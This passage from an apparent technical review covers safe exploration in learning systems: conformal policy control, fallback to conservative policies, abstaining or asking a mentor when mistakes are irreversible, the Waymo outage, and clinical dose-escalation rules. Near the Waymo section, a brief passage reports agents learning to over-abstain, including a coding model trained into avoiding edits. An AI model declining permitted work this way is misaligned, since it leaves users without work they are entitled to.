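3. Estimate the blend's violation rate from the calibration records, counting an action more heavily if the blend takes it more often than the safe policy did. Add one imaginary violation with the largest possible weight, to allow for the next, unseen action.
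4. Raise β from a low value until the estimate exceeds the tolerance, and use the last value that passed.

Suppose three actions have violation rates of 0%, 2% and 40%. The safe policy takes them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the new policy takes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The last two columns assume that the calibration records contain actions and violations in exactly these proportions.

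| Cap β | Share of each action | True violation rate | Estimate from 1,000 records | Estimate from 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (safe policy) | 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 50%, 45%, 5% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 37%, 56%, 7% | 4.1% | 4.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 36%, 55%, 9% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 12.7% |
| None (new policy) | 20%, 30%, 50% | 20.6% | 24.4% | 47.1% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the cap is just over 4 for 1,000 records and just under 1 for 100 records. The smaller sample would contain the dangerous action about once, so a single record would largely determine how dangerous the action appears.

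The system chooses each action by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the safe policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the new policy's probability of that action divided by β times the safe policy's, or always if that ratio is above 1. With β = 2, it accepts the first action 11% of the time and the other two always, which gives the 50%, 45% and 5% in the table. It needs five draws on average for each action it takes. The operator can change the tolerance at any time by recalculating the cap, without retraining either policy.

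The theorem guarantees that the expected violation rate is at most the tolerance plus a term that is larger when replacing one calibration record would change the cap more. It holds regardless of how violations depend on actions, but it requires exact weights. Those take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. The guarantee also covers only the average over situations, so a 5% overall rate could mean 50% for a tenth of users and zero for the rest.

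Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training data for three prediction tasks. It kept violations at the 20% tolerance and sometimes gave more accurate models than unrestricted choice. They then had a small language model propose sequences in a synthetic test that imitates designing biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the rules of the test. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on impossible sequences. These results are useful when a failure only wastes a laboratory test, but they are weak evidence about tolerances of 1% or less, which need far more calibration data.

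### Handing over to a conservative policy

In a task with many steps, an action that is harmless in itself may lead to a dangerous situation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an algorithm called SOOPER, which predicts what would happen if a conservative policy took over after the next action. The conservative policy comes from a simulator or from old data.

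Before each step, SOOPER adds up the safety cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the conservative policy, and a penalty for uncertainty in its model of the environment. It takes the action if the total is below the safety budget and otherwise follows the conservative policy. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 12 and the predicted remaining cost is 9. A penalty of 3 brings the total to 24, so SOOPER keeps exploring, but a penalty of 5 would bring it to 26 and trigger the conservative policy. As SOOPER collects more data, the penalty shrinks and the same action may become acceptable.

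Between runs, SOOPER trains the exploratory policy inside its learned model. A simulated run ends wherever a handover would occur, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the conservative policy would collect from there. The exploratory policy therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely get more reward by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which encourages it to collect the data that will shrink the penalty.

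Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected safety cost stays within the budget in every run, and that average regret per run tends to zero. The proof requires smooth dynamics with known limits, a model whose error bars contain the truth, and a conservative policy that is safe in every version of the environment consistent with the model. In practice they measured uncertainty by the disagreement among a group of neural networks, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

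SOOPER still did well in experiments. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those in training, it was the only one of four methods to stay within the safety limit on every task. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the conservative policy's reward over five repeats without exceeding the limit. But all these tasks consist of separate runs with a reset after each. Deployed products often have to learn without resets, which Wendl and colleagues leave as an open problem.

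### Loosening the limit between deployments

The operator of a recommender system may be able to replace its policy only a few times a year. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy from logs, requiring a lower bound on its value to exceed 95% of the old policy's value. The new policy almost never recommended new items, because the logs contain no results for them and the bound therefore assigns them a value of zero.

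Their remedy, DEPSUE, applies the limit to the running total over deployments. Before deployment k, it requires

lower bound for the next policy + measured values of the earlier ones > k × limit.

Suppose the old policy's value is 1 and the limit is 0.95. If the first deployment earns 1.05, the second needs to earn only 2 × 0.95 − 1.05 = 0.85. If familiar items are certain to be worth 1 and new ones are counted as worth zero, the share of new items can rise from 5% to 15%. The results from these new items then become data for the third policy.

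Kiyohara and colleagues tested this on a document-labelling dataset adapted to resemble recommendation, with 8,000 familiar labels and 2,000 new ones. Two standard methods broke the limit in all 30 runs. The table compares DEPSUE with a simple rule that follows the old policy 95% of the time and otherwise picks a new item at random.

| Old policy | Method | Value relative to old policy | Share of new items | Runs that broke the limit |
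|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | DEPSUE, 1 deployment | 1.094 | 9.1% | 0 of 30 |
| Poor | DEPSUE, 5 deployments | 1.032 | 10.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Poor | Simple rule | 0.992 | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Near-optimal | DEPSUE, 1 deployment | 1.038 | 1.1% | 0 of 30 |
| Near-optimal | DEPSUE, 5 deployments | 0.968 | 2.4% | 2 of 30 |
| Near-optimal | Simple rule | 0.978 | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |

DEPSUE was clearly better when the old policy was poor, because its improvements on that policy offset the losses from exploring. When the old policy was near-optimal, there was little to improve. The simple rule, which applies the conservative bandit's 19-to-1 ratio at random, then explored twice as much as DEPSUE, earned more and never broke the limit. An operator whose old policy is already good should therefore try the simple rule first.

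### Probing only with a way back

The dual controllers of the second section probe without checking whether they can recover. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, add that check in a method called Dual-gatekeeper. At each planning time it works as follows:

1. Plan several probing manoeuvres of different lengths, and pair each with a backup plan that continues the task without probing.
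2. Reject any pair unless both the backup and the manoeuvre followed by the backup are safe.
3. Reject any manoeuvre whose predicted extra cost would exceed what remains of an exploration budget.
4. Carry out the remaining manoeuvre with the best predicted gain in information, with a discount for longer ones. If none remains, follow a safe backup, or continue the last approved plan if no new backup passes.

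In one version of the gatekeeper, safety must hold for every value of the unknown quantities that is consistent with the data. Naveed and colleagues tested this version on a simulated quadrotor with unknown air drag. On the first of three courses, the quadrotor finished in 9.96 seconds with the gatekeeper, 10.78 when it learned only from ordinary flight, 13.98 with a fixed bonus for information and 18.68 without learning. On the other two courses, its time with ordinary learning was within 0.2 seconds of its time with the gatekeeper. A simulated racing car with unknown tyre grip took 76.4 seconds per lap with the gatekeeper, 77.1 with ordinary learning and about 245 without learning. In both simulations, most of the benefit came from ordinary learning, and deliberate probing added only a little.

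The racing version checks safety statistically, by simulating each plan 1,000 times. In a low-grip test with a tolerance of 1%, the chosen plan failed in none of the simulations and then ran without a violation. With tolerances of 5% and 10%, the plans failed in 22 and 66 simulations respectively, and both exceeded the tyre-force limit when carried out. The check worked as designed, because both failure rates were within the tolerances. But the tolerance applies to a single planning decision and a lap contains many, so the risk accumulates, as it does over many SafeOpt tests with rule-of-thumb error bars. An operator should set a tolerance for the whole period of operation and divide it among the decisions.

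### When the fallback fails

All these methods rely on the baseline being safe in the situations where the system uses it. A baseline's record comes from situations that its own actions led to, but after a handover it starts from a situation that the exploratory policy created. For example, a cautious driver with no accidents has not shown that they can recover from a skid that another driver caused. Wendl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that, from every state, the conservative policy is at least as safe as the best policy. The operator can test this assumption by handing control to the baseline at random moments during low-risk exploration and comparing the results with the baseline's usual record.

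The baseline can also get worse. Suppose its success rate falls from 70% to 60%, but the operator still has it recorded as 70%. The budget grows by 0.035 with each baseline action, even though each one falls 0.065 short of the 66.5% target on average. The system also avoids an option that reliably succeeds 65% of the time, which is now better than the baseline. To detect the decline, the operator can keep sending a small random share of requests to the baseline. 400 recent results are enough to estimate its success rate to within about 5 percentage points. Conformal policy control has the same weakness, and Prinster and colleagues advise monitoring for changes in the situations the system meets and recalibrating when they occur.

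A safe baseline doesn't help if it takes over too late. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If detecting the danger and handing over control take half a second, it needs 15 metres. A safety check that leaves out this delay will approve manoeuvres that end in a collision, so the operator should measure the delay on the real system and use the longest value. When the fallback is a person, the delay may be minutes. If no backup can undo an action, the system has to abstain or ask first.

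### Staying close to a mediocre policy

Staying close to the baseline protects users only as long as the baseline is good, and it can also keep the system from finding better actions. Under conformal policy control, an action the safe policy never takes has zero probability, whatever the cap. If the safe policy takes it once in 10,000 times, a cap of 2 in the earlier example raises that to at most five in 10,000. Wendl and colleagues similarly point out that a search that only pursues reward within the policies already known to be safe may never collect the data that would show a better policy outside that set to be safe. SOOPER therefore includes a bonus for uncertainty.

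Ordinary performance figures don't reveal this problem, so the operator should check how often the system falls back. Under the theorems for conservative bandits, fallback should become rare if a better option exists. If it stays frequent, the operator can use the upper confidence bounds to find out why. Suppose the baseline succeeds 70% of the time. An option with 300 successes in 500 trials has an upper bound of about 64%, so the baseline is better. An option with three successes in five trials has an upper bound of about 95%, so the system has too little data to tell which is better. If the exploration budget keeps growing while such options go untried, something other than the budget is blocking exploration, such as a baseline that never takes those actions or an uncertainty penalty that never shrinks.

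Replacing the baseline with the latest policy lets the system move further from its original behavior, but the permitted losses can accumulate. If each new baseline may be 5% worse than the last, ten replacements could leave the system with about 60% of its original performance. The operator should therefore keep the original baseline's results as a fixed reference and promote a new policy only after tests show that it performs at least as well as the original.

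## Abstaining or asking when a mistake cannot be undone

A conservative bandit saves up a budget before it risks a loss, so it needs to know the largest loss that one action can cause. No budget is large enough for some actions, such as a command that could wipe the only copy of a company's records or a surgical robot's movement that could kill a patient. In these cases, a system can abstain, which means doing nothing, or ask someone who knows more.

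### What regret guarantees take for granted

Most learning algorithms with proven regret bounds try every option and make up for early mistakes later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger of this approach with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent must choose between two actions it knows nothing about. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If these rewards are 1 and 0 per step, a wrong guess loses almost a million in reward over a million steps, and later learning can't reduce the loss because the agent can't undo its choice.

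Regret bounds usually exclude such cases by assumption:

- Bandit theory limits the expected loss from any one action, as Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn*.
- Reinforcement learning theory often assumes that someone resets the agent regularly, or that it can reach every state from every other.
- Some definitions compare the agent only with the best policy from its current position. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, since nothing better is available there.

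An operator should therefore check which assumption a guarantee uses. Resets are realistic in a simulator but not in a hospital.

A low average risk per step is also the wrong target when a mistake would be catastrophic, because small risks add up, as they do over many SafeOpt tests. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million steps, the average risk per step must be no more than about one in 100 million.

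### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even a weaker goal than low regret can be fatal. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. The theorem concerns agents that achieve this in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a program could calculate. The argument runs as follows:

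1. Suppose the agent keeps having the chance to press a button but presses it only ten times.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would pay the maximum reward for ever after an eleventh press.
3. The agent can't tell this environment from the real one, so it doesn't press there either. It then falls short of the best possible reward for ever, which contradicts the guarantee.
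4. The agent must therefore keep pressing the button without end, and the same holds for every other course of action.

If each press has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent survives 1,000 presses 37% of the time and 5,000 presses less than 1% of the time. Given unlimited time, it will certainly be destroyed unless it loses the ability to press the button, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The proof assumes that there is no way to get almost maximal reward forever in the real environment, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

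One reply is that the theorem sets no deadline, so it does not predict what will happen to a system that runs for a year. A stronger reply is that no sensible agent needs to be optimal in every computable world. For example, one of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from a great height would lead to flight, and was right not to try it.

An agent that weighs possibilities by Bayes' rule can give up in the same way. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, with a 50% chance that it never changes to 1. With a discount of 10% per step, one early test of this action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a test at step 100 fails, the chance that the action will ever give 1 drops to one in 103. Another test would then lower the expected value to 0.455 or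 less, so the agent stops testing for good. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon, and the agent may miss a better option, but stopping is reasonable when another test could be fatal.

### Acting only near familiar inputs

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that cannot ask for help. At each step it sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either acts or abstains. Acting means following an existing policy that works on familiar inputs. The reward for acting is at most 1 but has no lower limit, because gains usually level off and losses may not. The reward for abstaining is always zero, and the agent doesn't learn what reward it would have received by acting.

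The model measures unfamiliarity by distance from a fully familiar input, where acting is known to be worthwhile. It also assumes that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance, the same kind of limit that SafeOpt needs. For T steps and inputs with n dimensions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Mark out a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar input, and divide it into cells of width T^(−1/(n+2)).
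2. Abstain on any input outside the region.
3. For an input inside it, take the average reward from past actions in the same cell. Add a margin for noise and another for variation within the cell. Abstain if the total is still below zero.
4. Otherwise act, and update the average.

With a million steps, one dimension and L = 1, the region extends 13.8 units on either side of the familiar input and contains about 2,760 cells. Because the reward can fall by only 1 per unit of distance, a single trial can lose at most about 14. Inside the region, the agent acts in every cell until the evidence shows harm, so the algorithm is cautious only in how it chooses the region.

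Liaw and Plaut prove two impossibility results. The first concerns agents that always act on the first step, as many bandit algorithms do when they begin by trying each option. If extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance from the familiar input is infinite, some reward function gives such an agent infinite expected regret. Abstaining for a fixed number of steps before acting doesn't help. An agent therefore has to consider how unfamiliar an input is before it explores.

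The second result concerns the case where every input is far from familiar ones. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps, L is 1, and every input is 1,000 units from any familiar input. Acting might gain 1 at every step or lose 999 at every step, and the agent can find out which only by acting. Acting once may lose 999, while never acting avoids that loss but may forgo a total gain of 1,000. Either way, the agent's possible regret grows in proportion to the number of steps.

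Even between these extremes, the algorithm's regret is high when inputs have many dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound over a million steps is about 10,000 for one dimension and 316,000 for ten, plus up to 1 for every input outside the region. The guarantee also holds only if the inputs are independent and come from an unchanging source, and the values for L and the noise are correct. If L is really 10, a trial at the edge could lose 138 instead of 14. As with SafeOpt, comparing neighbouring results can reveal that L is wrong.

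The trusted region also grows with the planned number of steps, because under the theory any fixed loss is acceptable if the run is long enough. An operator who can't accept a loss above 2 should keep the radius at about 2/L, however long the system runs.

A system can also abstain too often on ordinary inputs. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) studies a classifier that sees ordinary cases mixed with cases chosen by an opponent, without knowing which are which. Earlier proofs show that, for some simple kinds of rule, every such learner makes on the order of √T errors or √T needless abstentions over T cases, or about 1,000 in a million. Montasser's algorithm does not need the earlier assumption that some rule fits all the labels. It can keep both needless abstentions and errors beyond those of the best rule to roughly T^(2/3), or 10,000 in a million, ignoring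 constant and logarithmic factors.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn what is safe from a mentor instead of by trying it, but it still has to know when to ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that an agent whose rate of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into more sections than the agent asks questions, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. The agent therefore has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

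The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of rules that a learner could pick up from examples. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend this result to high reward in environments with traps. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Propose an action, using a learner trained on the mentor's past answers.
2. Find the most similar past state in which the mentor chose that action.
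3. If that state is too different from the present one, ask the mentor, take the action the mentor shows and store the answer.
4. Otherwise take the proposed action. Occasionally ask anyway, to keep training the learner.

Both the number of questions and the regret relative to the mentor grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The 2024 algorithm needed more questions, about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table uses the newer formula without its constants.

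| Dimensions | Growth in questions | Share of steps with a question, 1 million steps | Share with a question, 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.75 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | T^0.83 | 10% | 4.6% |
| 10 | T^0.95 | 53% | 43% |

The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but with ten dimensions it still asks the mentor for help almost half the time after 100 million steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with existing data so that the mentor does not have to cover every kind of situation.

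The mentor must show what they would do in the present state, before the agent acts, and must follow the same policy throughout. They need not make the best possible decisions, but the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as they would, so if the mentor is unsafe, the agent will be too. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor exists who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

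The method also assumes that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps just above 3 mm, an agent that compares only sizes will treat a dangerous case as familiar. The occasional extra questions in step 4 can reveal this mistake, because the mentor will disagree with the agent in states the agent considers familiar.

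### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also use a mentor without a measure of similarity. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers many models of how the world might work and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. Take the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%.
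2. Score each plan by its expected reward in whichever of these models is worst for it, and select the plan with the highest score.
3. Draw one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and compute how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. Let the mentor act if this value beats the selected plan's score by more than a random margin, or if the score is zero. Otherwise follow the plan.

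Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designers never thought of it.

The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens, after which all reward stops. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against this model. If β is high enough, the model stays on the agent's list, and any plan that would immediately cause the event scores zero. But the required β can be extreme. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the model in which reward stops starts with 0.1%. To keep the chance of causing the event below 1%, the theorem requires β to be at least 99.999%.

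The guarantee also rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent's list of models includes the true world and the version in which the event ends all reward.
- The mentor's policy is among the policies the agent considers.
- Real rewards always stay above some fixed positive number.
- The agent can carry out the Bayesian calculation, which is infeasible for any rich set of models.

The mentor must also avoid the event, because the theorem doesn't restrict what the mentor does. The performance results hold only in the limit, so they don't establish how many questions the agent will ask.

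Pessimism also discourages beneficial new outcomes, because an untried cure is as unprecedented as a new kind of disaster. The agent can still improve on its mentor's habits. If a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favour heads. An earlier agent, Mentee, from Cohen, Catt and Hutter, plans for the average case instead of the worst one and leaves all exploration to its mentor. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it outperformed both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

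### Act, abstain or ask

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise gains 5. Asking a helper loses 1, and the helper always knows whether the action is safe.

| Choice | Result if safe (99%) | Result if harmful (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 5 | −1,000 | −5.05 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 4 | −1 | 3.95 |

If the chance of harm is p, acting is worth 5 − 1,005p and asking is worth 4 − 5p. The system should therefore act when p is below 0.1%, ask when p is between 0.1% and 80%, and abstain when p is higher. Without a helper to ask, it should act only when p is below about 0.5%. When p is 1%, asking is the best choice and is worth 3.95, or 494 if one answer settles 100 requests of the same kind.

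As the first section explained, showing that p is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 accident-free trials. Whether Cohen and Hutter's agent acts on its own also depends on what the 1% means. If 1% of such actions fail at random, every plausible model includes that risk, and the agent would not act on its own. But if the 1% is the probability of a model in which the action always causes harm, an agent with β at 95% ignores that model and acts. It needs a β of at least 99% to take the danger into account.

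### When the helper is wrong, slow or overloaded

If the helper mistakenly approves 10% of harmful actions, the value of asking falls from 3.95 to 2.95. If it approves more than 39.5% of them, abstaining is better than asking. If it approves everything, asking is worth −6.05, which is worse than acting without asking. The operator can test the helper by mixing in harmless requests that look dangerous. If the helper rejects 30 out of 30, its miss rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. The overall approval rate does not reveal the problem, because 99% of the actions are safe and even a helper that made no mistakes would approve nearly all of them.

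Delay also reduces the value of asking. If each minute of waiting adds a loss of 0.5, abstaining is better once the wait exceeds about eight minutes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the queue in the decision. A language model answers a question itself or passes it to experts, and it passes the question on only if the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from expert time and added congestion. Suppose the experts have a 50% chance of finishing one question in each round, and each round of waiting adds a loss of 0.1. With 19 questions already waiting, a new one will wait 40 rounds on average, which adds a loss of 4. In the example above, this would bring the total loss from asking to 5, slightly worse than abstaining.

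Their system learns how reliable the model is only from the questions it defers. It therefore starts with a low estimate of the model's reliability and defers more often while evidence is scarce. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies a similar problem in content moderation and warns against reserving some reviewers just for labelling, because a fixed share of reviewers can't adapt when the number of posts changes.

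Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, and they give the system no option to abstain. As the queue grows, the system accepts less reliable answers, and when the queue is full it accepts every answer. That may be tolerable for routine questions, but if an action is irreversible and the queue is full, the system should abstain.

### When doing nothing does harm

Abstention is safe only if nothing bad happens while the system waits. In the example above, suppose that leaving a patient untreated has a value of −8. Acting, at −5.05, is then better than abstaining, although asking is still best if a helper can answer in time. If both treatment and delay can cause permanent harm, Liaw and Plaut's guarantee doesn't apply, because their model assumes that abstaining is safe and has a value of zero.

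On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests created a backlog, and slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo told a public hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block rescuers in an earthquake or fire. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management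 failure".

Average demand is a poor guide to how many helpers a system needs, because one event can make every unit ask for help at once. If 50 helpers each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 100 requests a minute, which may be enough on an ordinary day. But if 1,000 cars ask at once, the last one waits ten minutes for an answer. An operator should test the helpers against a surge like this before relying on them.

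Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. The cars now ask fewer questions, but safety depends more on their own judgement at dark junctions.

Language-model agents can abstain by quitting a task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that giving agents an explicit option to quit made them much safer on ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tool use, and only slightly less helpful. But quitting is a crude response to an ambiguity that a clarifying question might resolve. Agents can also learn to abstain too much if training penalises failed work but not missing work, as happened with a coding model that learned to avoid edits. An operator can check for this by giving the agent tasks known to be safe and counting how many it declines.

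How a system abstains also matters. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, which blocks the road less than stopping at a junction to wait for an answer.

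## Dose escalation and stopping rules in clinical trials

A system can get help only if someone knows the answer. In a first-in-human drug trial, nobody knows what dose people can tolerate, because animal studies give only a rough idea. Doctors therefore start with a very low dose, give it to a few people and raise it in planned steps. An operator who gradually releases an update to more users has a similar problem.

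### The 3+3 rule

Before a cancer trial, the investigators list the side effects serious enough to limit the dose, called dose-limiting toxicities. They then look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest that keeps the share of patients with such toxicities within a target. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* gives the usual target as 20–33%. Patients accept such a high rate partly because many no longer respond to standard treatment. Traditional chemotherapy is unlikely to help at doses too low to cause harm.

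The most common method is the 3+3 rule, which Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology*, set out as follows:

1. Give three patients the current dose.
2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, raise the dose and return to step 1.
3. If one does, give three more patients the same dose. Raise the dose if none of these three has a toxicity.
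4. If two or more patients at a dose have a toxicity, stop. The dose below is the estimate of the maximum tolerated dose.

Let p be the toxicity rate at the current dose and q = 1 − p. The trial escalates if the first three patients are all free of toxicity, or if exactly one of them is affected and the next three are not. The chance of this is

q³ + 3pq² × q³ = q³ + 3pq⁵.

The chance that a trial escalates past a dose that harms 30% of patients is 0.343 + 0.151, or about 49%. For a dose that harms half of patients, it is 0.125 + 0.047, or about 17%. For a dose that harms 20%, it is 71%, so 29% of trials stop at a dose that meets a 20% target and recommend a lower one.

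### Learning from every dose at once

The 3+3 rule ignores what happened at other doses. The continual reassessment method (CRM) fits a single curve to all the results:

1. Before the trial, statisticians guess the toxicity rate at each dose. They call this list of guesses the skeleton.
2. They let one unknown number shift the whole curve. In the version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated, the rate at each dose is the guess raised to an unknown power.
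3. After each patient or small group, Bayes' rule updates the power, and with it the estimated rate at every dose.
4. The next patient receives the highest dose whose estimated rate is within the target, but the trial never skips an untested dose.
5. The trial ends at a planned number of patients, or when the recommended dose stops changing.

Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) replaces step 4 with a cap, such as 25%, on the estimated chance that the next dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose.

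Suppose the skeleton is 3%, 10%, 20% and 35%, the target is 20%, and the power is equally likely to be 2, 1 or ½, which give a mild, a middle and a severe curve respectively. Three patients at dose 1 and three at dose 2 have no toxicity, but the first patient at dose 3 does.

| Dose | Mild, middle and severe curves | Estimated rate after six clean patients | Chance of exceeding 20% | Estimated rate after the toxicity | Chance of exceeding 20% |
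|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1%, 3%, 17% | 3% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| 2 | 1%, 10%, 32% | 7% | 10% | 16% | 32% |
| 3 | 4%, 20%, 45% | 14% | 10% | 25% | 32% |
| 4 | 12%, 35%, 59% | 25% | 47% | 39% | 85% |

After six patients without toxicity, both methods recommend dose 3. After the toxicity, the CRM returns to dose 2, where the estimated toxicity rate is 16%. EWOC returns to dose 1, because there is a 32% chance that dose 2's toxicity rate is over the limit. The 3+3 rule would first complete its group of three at dose 3.

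Both methods depend on the assumed curve. *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models for dose-escalation phase 1 oncology* compared several skeletons using toxicity curves from real trials. For one drug, the CRM found the right dose in 34.8% to 71.7% of simulations, depending on the skeleton, compared with 64.9% for the 3+3 rule. Statisticians can check for this weakness beforehand by simulating the trial with several skeletons and several true curves. During the trial, a toxicity rate that keeps differing from the fitted curve at the same dose is a warning sign.

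A cap on overdosing can also be too strict. In the simulations of *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, a model with a 25% cap tended to stop escalating early and rarely selected the right dose, especially when the right dose was the lowest one.

### How often each design is right

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated eleven designs on three toxicity curves. The right dose had a toxicity rate of 20% on every curve, but the rates at the neighbouring doses differed.

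| Rates just below, at and just above the right dose | Design | Trials that chose the right dose | Patients overdosed | Patients given too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 20%, 71% | 3+3 | 68% | 18% | 50% |
| | CRM | 76% | 9% | 44% |
| | EWOC | 70% | 12% | 40% |
| 6%, 20%, 42% | 3+3 | 49% | 23% | 49% |
| | CRM | 74% | 15% | 43% |
| | EWOC | 57% | 30% | 23% |
| 9%, 20%, 34% | 3+3 | 37% | 24% | 50% |
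| | CRM | 54% | 16% | 50% |
| | EWOC | 40% | 36% | 24% |

The CRM was the most accurate of the three throughout, but its trials had 21 or 24 patients, while the 3+3 trials averaged 13 to 15. It therefore overdosed a smaller share of patients but about the same number of people, between two and four per trial. Larger trials can't explain the whole advantage, though, because the CRM needed only about 12 patients in *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*. With true toxicity rates of 0%, 30%, 40% and 60%, it chose the 30% dose in 62% of trials, against 35% for the 3+3 rule. The 3+3 trials settled on the dose with no toxicity half the time, as the formula predicts. That comparison is a little unfair to the 3+3 rule, which suits a target nearer 20%.

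EWOC (escalation with overdose control) overdosed more patients than the 3+3 rule on two of the three curves. EWOC caps the estimated chance of an overdose, and that estimate may be too low if the true curve has a different shape from the model's.

Raising the dose faster is riskier. Accelerated titration, which gives each dose to a single patient until the first toxicity and then switches to the 3+3 rule, needed a median of only six to eight patients but overdosed 43–49% of them. Starting at a lower dose mainly wastes time. When 3+3 trials on the first curve began three dose levels lower, they still found the right dose 68% of the time, but the median trial grew from 12 patients to 21, and the share of patients given too low a dose rose from 50% to 71%.

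Clinical trials have often used simple dose-escalation rules. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, found that 49% of 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs used the 3+3 rule, 42% used accelerated titration and only 7% used a modified continual reassessment method (CRM). Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suggest that simple rules may still be in use only because they are easy to explain.

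### TGN1412 and the gap between patients

All these designs depend on doctors seeing the effect of one dose before they give the next. On 13 March 2006, a research unit in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. The infusions began about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before anyone could judge the first man's reaction. Within about 90 minutes they all fell ill with a severe immune response. Several of their organs failed, but all six survived. Researchers later found that the monkeys' corresponding immune cells lacked the antibody's target, which explains why the monkeys had not reacted the same way.

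If a reaction takes 90 minutes to appear and doses are ten minutes apart, nine people can receive the drug before anyone reacts. Waiting a day between the first person and the second would reduce that number to one. An expert group appointed by the British government recommended such staggered dosing for high-risk drugs. It also recommended taking into account the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, rather than relying on the highest dose that animals tolerate. The European Medicines Agency included both ideas in a 2007 guideline, which it extended in 2017. Staggering protects only against harms that appear within the gap, so investigators have to base the length of the gap on what they know about how the drug acts.

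### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

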